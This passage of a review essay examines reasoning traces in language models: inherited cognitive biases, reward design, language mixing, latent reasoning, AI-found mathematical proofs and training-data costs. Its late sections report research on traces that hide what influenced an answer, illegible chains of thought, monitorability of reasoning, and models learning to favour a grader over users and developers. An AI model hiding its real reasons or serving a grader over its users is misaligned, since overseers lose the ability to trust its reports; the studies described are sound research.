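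Anchoring was the only bias that the models clearly shared with people. Its average score was 0.163, so on a scale with 11 options an irrelevant number moved the answer by about 1.6 options. Framing had the opposite effect to the one seen in people, with a score of −0.336. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, averaged −0.586, but scores varied so much across the five items that this result is uncertain. Kraishan suggests that models may have learned to choose whatever is worth most on average, which would look like reversed loss aversion. A model that reverses a human bias can still be irrational, but it hasn't simply copied the human error.

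More thinking didn't reduce the bias either, although the test covered only a narrow range of thinking amounts. When allowed 8,192 tokens of thought, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118. R1 used about 1,600, far fewer than it uses on competition mathematics. For GPT-5.1, turning thinking on made the shifts slightly larger. Telling the models to restate every number in the question lowered anchoring on all five items that tested for it, but by only 0.015 on average.

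### Opposite results for the same model

Two studies tested Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode on and off, for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Thinking almost removed the bias in one study and made it much worse in the other.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models rules about imaginary things, followed by new facts. In a simplified version, kitylus are normally blue and Atool is a kitylu, so the model concludes that Atool is blue. It then learns a fact that either supports this conclusion or defeats it, for instance that Atool is an exception. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on this kind of problem after supporting facts than after defeating ones. Turning thinking on reduced the gap to less than one point.

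Thinking doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, also had a gap of 67 points. It answered correctly after about 87% of supporting facts and 20% of defeating ones. Yet when asked separately what a defeating fact did, it correctly answered 95% of the time that the fact weakened the conclusion. On problems about which categories inherit which properties, its gap was close to zero. Some of these gaps may also reflect difficulty, since withdrawing a conclusion can take more steps than keeping it. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test people on these problems, so their results don't show whether people would have the same gap.

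*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapts an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess. Testing 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because it fits the real rule, "any increasing numbers", but not the guess, and so shows that the guess is wrong. Wason divided the number of tests that contradicted a participant's current guess by the number that fitted it. A low ratio indicates confirmation bias. The six participants whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24.

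Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a range of hidden rules and 45 turns to find each one.

| Model | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on | Rules found, thinking off | Rules found, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.15 | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 0.19 | 23% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.14 | 33% | 41% |

All three models found more rules when they reasoned at length, even though they tried less often to disprove their guesses. Testing mostly cases that fit a guess isn't always a mistake, because such a test can still refute the guess if the real rule is narrower. But the hidden rules in this study were generally broad, and across models, testing a higher proportion of cases that didn't fit the guess was associated with more success.

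The two studies measure different abilities, and a single score for "confirmation bias" would hide the difference. Sadhu and colleagues gave the model contrary evidence and checked whether it accepted it, while Jhaveri and colleagues left the model to look for such evidence itself. Reasoning may help Qwen3-32B work through evidence it is given without making it more likely to look for evidence against its own guess.

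### Training a model out of a bias

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with a technique psychologists developed for people. They prompted the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.54, and the share of rules it found rose from 41% to 61%.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on traces the models had written under this prompt, so that they would test their guesses in the same way without being told to. This raised their success rate to about the level achieved with the prompt. The models also became less biased and more successful at a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. When told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more tries, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 mathematics problems,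 compared with 33% for the original. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance.

This experiment supports one part of DeepSeek's argument by showing that imitation can pass on a general habit of thought along with particular answers. If a good habit can spread from a number game to mathematics, a bad one might too. But here the model wrote both the biased and the less biased reasoning, and the remedy came from research on people, so the result isn't evidence that human authorship makes a trace biased.

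### Human judgement in the reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove bias by itself, because it favours whatever earns a reward. If people decide the rewards, the model can learn their biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 0.67 on the certainty effect, while its predecessor without that training scored 0.24. OpenAI didn't publish all the differences between the two models, so the feedback may not explain the whole increase.

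Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used human choices as the answer key. One of their problems offers $27 for certain, or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble is worth $31.70 on average, and about 71% of people chose it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to reason about such problems and predict the percentage. If it predicted a share o and the real share was p, its main reward was

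$$1-|o-p|.$$

Psychological factors and cognitive biases appeared more often in the model's traces as training progressed. Calculating average values and considering people's dislike of risk remained the most common steps, each making up roughly a third of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the human choices with simulated ones that always favored the option worth more on average, the traces shifted towards calculating and comparing those averages. The reward therefore shaped the reasoning, even though the model had no example traces to imitate.

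The model was learning to predict people's choices, and predicting biased people well requires accounting for their biases. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the model's own choices became more biased. They also doubt that reinforcement learning would have led a model to come up with prospect theory, the best-known account of these biases, if the pretraining text hadn't described it.

An answer key for mathematics contains no such preferences, but training with one can correct a bias only where the bias leads to wrong answers. Algebra problems rarely include an irrelevant number that tempts the solver to adjust an estimate, so a model could practise on thousands of them without losing a reward because of anchoring. This may be why R1 is no better than V3 on management decisions.

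### Preferred methods

Models also have strong preferences among correct methods. In *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 500 solutions to each of several AIME problems, then grouped the solutions by strategy. The most common strategy was often more than twice as frequent as all the others combined. GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model, so this experiment doesn't show how training on long traces affects the preference.

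The researchers call an uneven spread of strategies a bias, though it can improve performance. They show that if longer solutions contain more errors, a model that favours a short method will do better than one that tries all methods equally often. The preference does harm when the favoured method is long and unreliable. To correct it, they list the possible strategies, give each the same number of attempts, discard the strategies that produce inconsistent answers and take a majority vote.

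A strong preference could also limit what reinforcement learning discovers, since training can't reward a method the model almost never tries. Annotators who all use the same method could make the alternatives that rare, but so could pretraining text or earlier reinforcement learning. The study doesn't identify where GPT-4o-mini's preferences came from.

### An experiment that would settle the question

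Du, Chandra and their colleagues compared human-written with model-written traces but measured accuracy, not cognitive bias. The studies that measured bias didn't compare models trained on these two kinds of traces. An experiment that did both would have to start with problems that people get wrong in predictable ways, such as estimating probabilities, judging arguments and testing hypotheses. Traces from school algebra might contain too few of these errors for a model to learn them.

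Researchers could record people thinking aloud about these problems, collect model-written traces with similar lengths, numbers of dead ends and shares of correct answers, and fine-tune copies of a single base model on different versions:

| Training data | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| No new traces | Which biases the base model already has |
| Human traces | Whether training on them makes those biases stronger |
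| Model-written traces | Whether the effect is specific to human authors |
| Human traces reworded by a model, with the same reasoning | Whether wording causes the effect |
| Human traces without the biased steps | Whether the errors themselves cause it |

Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much the results depend on pretraining. Training another copy by reinforcement learning on the same problems would test DeepSeek's preferred alternative.

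Researchers should give every copy the same bias tests before and after training, including neutral versions that show whether it can do the task at all. The tests would also need more items than most existing ones. Kraishan used 30 items, but researchers would need about 110 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one Kraishan measured, if it varied as much from item to item.

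The results would support DeepSeek's claim if only the human traces, reworded or not, strengthened the biases. If all the copies kept roughly the biases of their base model, human-written traces would not be the main source of the biases.

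## Observations of how trained models reason

DeepSeek argued that human-written traces keep models from exploring "non-human-like reasoning pathways". That phrase could describe text that no person would write, a strategy that no person has used, or computation that a model never puts into words. Each can occur without the others. For example, a model might write in a mixture of Chinese and English while using a school method, such as squaring both sides of an equation twice to remove nested roots. A proof in perfect English might depend on an idea that nobody had thought of before, and a model that prints only its answer might have used a familiar method or a new one.

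### Text that no person would write

R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is the best-known example of strange text. When DeepSeek trained R1, it discouraged the mixing with an extra reward,

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}},$$

which it added to the reward for a correct answer. A trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones earns 0.9 on an English question. The formula takes no account of the method, so a model can earn the full reward by translating its reasoning instead of changing it.

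Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning. With it, the model kept to one language, its mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its programming scores fell slightly. If switching languages were a powerful way to reason, the mathematics scores should have fallen too, but a small distilled model may benefit less from switching than R1-Zero did.

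Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a larger drop in performance. When they forced a model that already mixed languages to write in only one, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. The two results are compatible because DeepSeek's reward acted during training, which gave the model time to learn to express the same steps in one language. A ban imposed after training blocks words that the model has come to rely on. Switching languages may therefore help a model that already does it, even if another model could do equally well without it.

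*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examines the structure of R1's traces. A typical trace restates the problem, works through to a first answer, reconsiders that answer several times, and then commits to one. In many of the later cycles, R1 returned to formulations of the problem that it had already examined, which made it harder to explore others. The researchers call this rumination. The finding is awkward for DeepSeek, which had hoped that reinforcement learning would free a model to explore, although reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, given R1's cold start.

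The same researchers found that R1's accuracy peaked at a certain length of reasoning and was lower for longer traces. When R1 multiplied numbers of moderate length, its accuracy rose with the length of the trace and then fell. It got short multiplications right and very long ones wrong, regardless of how much it wrote. But R1 chose these trace lengths itself, so a very long trace may be a sign that the model had already gone wrong, in which case cutting it short wouldn't have corrected the answer.

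Some of R1's behaviour resembled human reading. It wrote more about sentences whose grammar misleads people, such as "The old man the boats", than about ordinary ones. But it also wrote long, repetitive traces about simple sentences that people understand without effort. Its reasoning looked more like a human method continued for too long than a different method.

Other models have produced text that is much harder to follow. Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and found that most of them wrote partly illegible traces, followed by fully readable answers. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The traces became harder to read as the questions became harder. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its trace, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have helped the model answer correctly.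 Yet among repeated attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more accurate. Some of the fall may also have occurred because deleting passages leaves a text unlike anything the model would write.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found more reassuring results in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model rate traces on whether a reader could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. Several leading models scored well on difficult tests. These ratings could be too high, because a language model may be able to follow text that a person couldn't. Legibility also differs between developers' models, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce illegible text.

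### Strategies that no person has used

Mathematics is a better test of whether models find new strategies, because specialists can read a proof and say which ideas they recognise. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. This alone doesn't show that the systems found new strategies, because a model can also go beyond human achievement by trying more combinations of known ideas, or by taking a calculation further than anyone would have the patience for.

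The result that most clearly builds on human work concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes time proportional to n² for n numbers, and many results in complexity theory assumed that this exponent could not be lowered. An internal Anthropic model found a way to lower it. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. The importance of the 3SUM result is theoretical, since the new exponent reduces the running time for a list of a million numbers by only about 1%.

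The new algorithm multiplies a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one. The product has N² entries, but 3SUM needs only some of them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams start from a variant of Don Coppersmith's method for multiplying such matrices and keep only the operations that contribute to the entries they need. Reductions already published by other researchers then extend the saving to 3SUM and shortest paths.

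Vassilevska Williams recognised the approach as her own. She had long believed that a set of related conjectures was false, and her student Shyan Akmal had tried to refute them in the same way with other matrix multiplication schemes. None of these worked, and Akmal's notes had been untouched since March 2023. After seeing the model's proof, she gave the notes to two publicly available Claude models, together with Coppersmith's 1982 paper and the paper that stated the conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour. Without the notes, neither succeeded in three tries. Coppersmith's paper was a large hint, because the earlier attempts had lacked the right scheme. Still, people had already thought of the strategy, and the model's contribution was to carry it through.

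An earlier result on prime numbers also used familiar ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected a proof to require new concepts, but this one connected existing ones in unsuspected ways, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Specialists had worked through the argument by then, which gives his opinion more weight.

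They have had less success with the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their expected distribution.

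*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations. The basic quantity is a sum over primes and their powers,

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)y,$$

where Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The terms after the sum cancel its expected growth and leave the fluctuations. A zero with real part 0.6 would make G(y) swing up and down by an amount that grows like y^0.6. When y is 10²⁰, that is about 10¹², ignoring constants, whereas zeros on the line produce swings of around 10¹⁰.

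The hard estimate shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below a bound only slightly higher than y^0.5 over long stretches of numbers. A proof using the Mellin transform, a standard tool, then shows that no zero lies to the right of 1/2, because such a zero would eventually make the sum exceed the bound. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so none can lie to the left either.

Any new strategy is therefore probably in the estimate. Its main ingredient is the theta lift, an established procedure for turning one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries. The proof chains together about √x of these lifts, or about 1,000 when x = 1,000,000. Alpöge chose the general direction, which comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem. He credits Claude with the length of the chain and expects it to astonish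 other mathematicians. Models in the controlled experiments on composition also learned to build longer chains of known operations, but this chain is so long that it arguably amounts to a new idea.

Most other comments on the methods stress their familiar parts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Terence Tao had predicted in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The proof seems to fit the second description better.

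Zador also tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The other four were another AI proof and three by people, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields, both the highest figures of the five. Zador warns that the sorting was automatic and relied heavily on file names. Length also complicates the comparison, because a proof with many unnecessary steps tends to include more fields. Alpöge himself expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

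These judgements may change, since people understand some parts of the proof much better than others. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from the main estimate but reduces that estimate to thirteen statements it leaves unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation and also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. So far, people have rewritten only the more conventional half of the argument. If the proof contains a strategy foreign to human mathematics, it would be in the other half.

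McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of computer-checked proof, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. That comparison is fair as a judgement of the achievement but premature as a judgement of the method, because Go players could see move 37 on the board and discuss what it did.

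Google DeepMind's December result concerns the class group, which measures how unique factorization fails in a number system. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but in the system that adds √−5 to them, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for any prime ℓ greater than 2, the number of class group elements x with ℓx = 0 averages exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields, a family that includes the √−5 example. Mathematicians had proved this only for ℓ = 3, in 1971. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic, a system of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved it for ℓ = 5.

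The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan describes the main steps in 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The equation 5x = 0 adds five copies of x, which makes it much harder to handle than 3x = 0. The agents introduced a second element, y = 2x. Since 5x = 0, doubling y gives 4x, which equals −x. The single equation therefore becomes a pair,

$$x+x-y=0,\qquad y+y+x=0,$$

and each of these adds only three terms. Manjul Bhargava had already shown how to represent three elements that add up to zero as a cube with a whole number at each corner. The agents glued two such cubes together along a shared slice, which turned a problem of degree five into two linked problems of degree three.

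Counting the glued cubes was still difficult because the errors were large and irregular. The agents transformed the problem into a dual form and used ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages in moving systems, to show that the errors cancel out. They had first shown that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, then that it is bounded, then that it is greater than 1, and finally that it equals 2.

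Bhargava's cubes and ergodic theory are human inventions, but joining two cubes to handle the prime 5 appears to be a strategy that people hadn't used. It works where earlier strategies had failed, which makes it a good candidate for a strategy that is both "superior" and "non-human-like". People can still understand it. Pagano grasped the central idea only after the agents had finished the proof, then extended it to all odd primes and gave it back to them. The agents used this more general version to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and new results about other class groups. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles similarly learned from a machine. However, both published accounts rely on DeepMind's own papers and documents, and an outside specialist might recognise an older source for the idea.

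None of these results tests whether human-written traces hold a model back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind haven't published which traces they used to train the models involved, and all of the models had learned from human mathematics in pretraining. Cogentic also adds to its underlying model by having several agents try different approaches, having others attack their drafts, and keeping a record of proven intermediate results and dead ends. An unusual idea might come from that arrangement as much as from any single agent's reasoning. The results do show that AI systems trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning can still find methods that people had missed.

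### Reasoning without words

A language model calculates a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, before it writes each token. It normally uses the hidden state to choose one token, which becomes its next input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each choice passes on at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. The model doesn't pass on the rest of the final hidden state this way, although it can still use its earlier internal calculations.

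Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this bottleneck in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* with a method called Coconut. During part of the reasoning, the model skips choosing a token and feeds its hidden state back in as the next input. It takes a fixed number of these steps, then writes its answer in words. The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 with grade-school mathematics and two sets of logic puzzles.

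| Task | No reasoning steps | Written steps | Continuous steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| ProntoQA (simple logic) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ProsQA (logic that requires planning) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Continuous reasoning did far better than written reasoning on ProsQA, where the model has to find a route through a network of statements such as "every zhorpus is a rempus". A hidden state can give some weight to several branches at once and drop the bad ones later, somewhat like a breadth-first search, while a written step commits the model to one branch. On mathematics, continuous steps were better than none but clearly worse than written ones.

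Coconut still relied on written traces to train the model. Training began with ordinary worked steps and replaced them, a few at a time, with steps not expressed in words. Without this gradual replacement, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.4%, slightly below the score with no reasoning steps at all.

Later studies strengthened both the theory and the results. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use D continuous reasoning steps to determine whether one point in a network leads to another, where D is the longest of the shortest routes between points. For written reasoning in models of fixed depth, the best known guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. *CODI* (2025) trained a single model to reason both in words and in vectors, and to match its internal state just before the answer across the two. At GPT-2 scale,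 continuous reasoning trained this way did as well as written reasoning on GSM8K.

The most relevant of these experiments to DeepSeek's argument used no example traces. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with up to 8 billion parameters to reason in "soft" tokens. If a model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4, its next input is a blend of the two words in those proportions, plus random noise to make it explore. On mathematics tests, the resulting models matched ordinary ones when given one attempt per problem (pass@1) and beat them when given 32 (pass@32), so they could solve a wider range of problems.

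That fits Silver and Sutton's suspicion that human language isn't the best medium for machine thought. But the models did best when they trained with soft tokens and then answered test questions in ordinary words. The benefit seems to have come from broader exploration during training, and developers could keep it while still having readable reasoning. Even ordinary written reasoning omits much of a model's computation, since the model carries out many layers of calculation for every token. People don't put all their thinking into words either, so leaving some reasoning unwritten doesn't by itself make a method non-human.

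### Readable steps, graders and trust

Readable steps let people check how a model reached its answer, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. The base model made two mistakes in the candy hearts problem but still reached the correct answer, so a reader can find them only by following its arithmetic. If the model had done the same work in continuous vectors, a reader would have had no steps to check.

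Mathematicians can be confident in the Riemann proof, even though they can't yet follow it, because software has checked it. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files of the Lean code, and two independently written checking programs accepted the proof, which depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Few other subjects have anything like Lean. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommends a treatment has to rely on its stated reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

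Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' traces mention what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. R1's trace did so 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%. In the other cases, the trace gave a readable argument that left out the hint, so a person who read only the trace would have been misled about why the model chose its answer. However, the hints made little difference to how the questions should be solved, and a trace may be more likely to include information that the model needs for a long calculation.

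The case for readable traces is stronger when training rewards only outcomes. A model rewarded for satisfying a grader can learn to do what the grader prefers, even where users or developers would prefer something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each copy that its grader favoured one behaviour and that its users or developers favoured another. Copies from later in the run followed the grader's supposed preference more often.

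The experiment identifies a drawback of the method that DeepSeek prefers. The drawback should be small where the answer key is reliable, but some checks are less reliable. For example, a program can pass its tests without working correctly. The experiment doesn't show that imitating people would have prevented it, because there was no comparison with a model trained on human-written traces.

Developers can make traces more readable by starting from human-like examples or by rewarding a readable style, and DeepSeek did both for R1. But a model might learn to write more like a person without its text becoming a better record of what it computed. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often wrote "I". The cold-start traces used to train R1 already had that conversational voice, so R1's use of "I" is not evidence of how it works inside.

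Guo and colleagues concede that this style may lead users to place "unwarranted trust" in the model. They attribute R1's vivid reasoning mainly to patterns that DeepSeek engineered, and warn against reading it as a sign of human-like intelligence. Changing a step in a trace and checking whether the answer changes is a safer test of whether to trust the trace than how natural it sounds. If R1 writes that two angles are equal, and still reaches the same answer after someone edits the line to say they differ, the original line probably didn't lead to that answer.

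## What developers' records show about cost and choice of method

Developers' technical reports give figures that can test DeepSeek's claim that human-written traces are slow to scale.

### From writing solutions to checking them

OpenAI paid people to write the problems and solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It first hired freelancers on Upwork and then used Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, report that the set contains 8,500 problems, each with a solution of two to eight steps. The researchers estimated that the largest GPT-3 model would need at least 100 times as much training data to solve 80% of the test problems. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so the model would need at least 750,000. Instead of collecting more solutions, the researchers trained a second model to judge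 the first model's attempts and pick the best of 100. This helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, used existing material, taking 12,500 problems from contests held over several decades. Training on the step-by-step solutions raised accuracy by a tenth compared with training on answers alone. But the models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, and the best model solved only 6.9% of the problems. They calculated that, on the trends of the time, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, later scored 95.9% on a 500-problem subset. Forecasts of how much data or computing power a method needs can be badly wrong when base models and training methods improve.

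By 2023 OpenAI was paying people to mark solutions instead of writing them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, a set of 800,000 judgements on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To make the most of their time, OpenAI mainly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. A process reward model trained on these judgements could pick a correct solution from many attempts for 78.2% of test problems.

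Lightman and colleagues wanted to know how much their method of choosing solutions had helped, but repeating the data collection with people would have cost too much. They instead used their large reward model to label data for smaller models, and estimated that their selection method made the data 2.6 times as efficient.

Other researchers have since used models to do the marking itself. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls step-by-step human labelling prohibitively expensive at scale. *VersaPRM* (2025) used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, given the correct answer in its prompt, to find the first error in each solution. The researchers checked three solutions for each of 30 questions and judged the model's labels about as accurate as human-made ones.

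*PRO-Step* (2026) applies the same approach to models that search for information before answering. The researchers marked 50 attempts themselves and agreed with the labelling model 84% of the time. They also compared its labels with those of a frontier model, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 on answers but 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of this comparison, but the low score suggests that even strong models disagree about what makes a step useful.

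In these projects, people first wrote thousands of solutions, then marked thousands of model-written ones, and later spot-checked a few dozen. The reports don't list what they were paid.

### What R1's training data cost

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 804,745 examples, three quarters of them in mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues report that creating this data took 5,000 GPU hours. At their assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $10,000, or about 1.2 cents per example.

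Paying people to write these examples would cost far more. The average example is 5,355 tokens long, or very roughly 4,000 words. Typing it at 40 words a minute would take 100 minutes, without any pauses to think. At an assumed $60 an hour, each example would cost $100 and the whole set about $80 million. The typing would take 1.3 million hours in total, or a year's work for about 670 people.

The figure of 1.2 cents leaves out several costs. Annotators reworded some of the cold-start traces and checked others, and DeepSeek doesn't say how long this took. It also reused some of the general examples from its earlier V3 model. Most importantly, DeepSeek first had to train a model that could write good traces. The three items in its accounts are:

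| Item | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Dividing the entire $294,000 among the examples gives about 37 cents each. That figure excludes the cost of staff, pretraining the base model and trial runs on a smaller model, but it is far below $100. At this volume, DeepSeek's claim about scale is clearly right.

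Shorter human solutions would be much cheaper. The GSM8K writers needed only a few lines per problem, and a competition solution may fit on half a page. But short solutions usually leave out the search for the answer, so a developer who wants people to record their dead ends has to pay for longer solutions.

### Whether a model needs so many

Two studies from early 2025 got large improvements from a thousand traces or fewer. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces written by Gemini Thinking Experimental, a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's assumed price. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, which either cuts the model's reasoning short or makes it continue past the point where it would have stopped.

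The researchers had chosen the questions for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool improved results only slightly, while training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave much worse results. Only 53.6% of the chosen traces reached the correct answer, which fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from solutions with wrong answers.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 800 traces from R1 and two other reasoning models, and compared the result with training on much larger datasets.

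| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 16.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath (worked solutions) | 100,000 | 6.5% | 25.8% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts (R1 traces) | 114,000 | 50.2% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| LIMO (selected model-written traces) | 800 | 63.3% | 70.7% | 78.1% |

A hundred thousand worked solutions made the model worse, and 800 long traces made it far better, so the kind of example evidently matters more than the number. (The untrained model's AIME score differs between the two studies by about three problems out of 30, a reminder of how much scores on so small a test depend on the testing method.)

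The final dataset was small, but selecting it took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve within four attempts. They then had a stronger model try each remaining problem 32 times and kept the 2,125 that it solved between one and three times. They ranked the traces with a formula that gave 30% of the weight to length and the rest to the frequency of words such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore". It isn't clear why this worked, since the NVIDIA team found that deleting similar phrases from its traces made little difference.

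Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the base model already learned the mathematics in pretraining and needs only a few demonstrations of how to use it in long chains of reasoning. That would also explain why Cobbe and colleagues expected to need 750,000 problems. GPT-3 had learned far less mathematics in pretraining, so it had more to learn from fine-tuning.

The source of the traces also matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version of the *s1* dataset that replaced the Gemini traces with traces from R1. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the full R1 traces, and it scored 64.4% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. If these scores are comparable, the other 799,000 examples added only about eight points on this test, although they also covered programming, writing and much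 else.

At $100 each, a thousand human-written traces would cost $100,000, about a third of R1's reported training cost. Any large developer could afford that, so price alone can't explain why developers don't rely on people for small, carefully chosen sets. They would also need to believe that training on human traces works as well as training on model-written ones, and the poor results from NVIDIA's 50 human traces give them little reason to believe that.

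### The people behind the answer key

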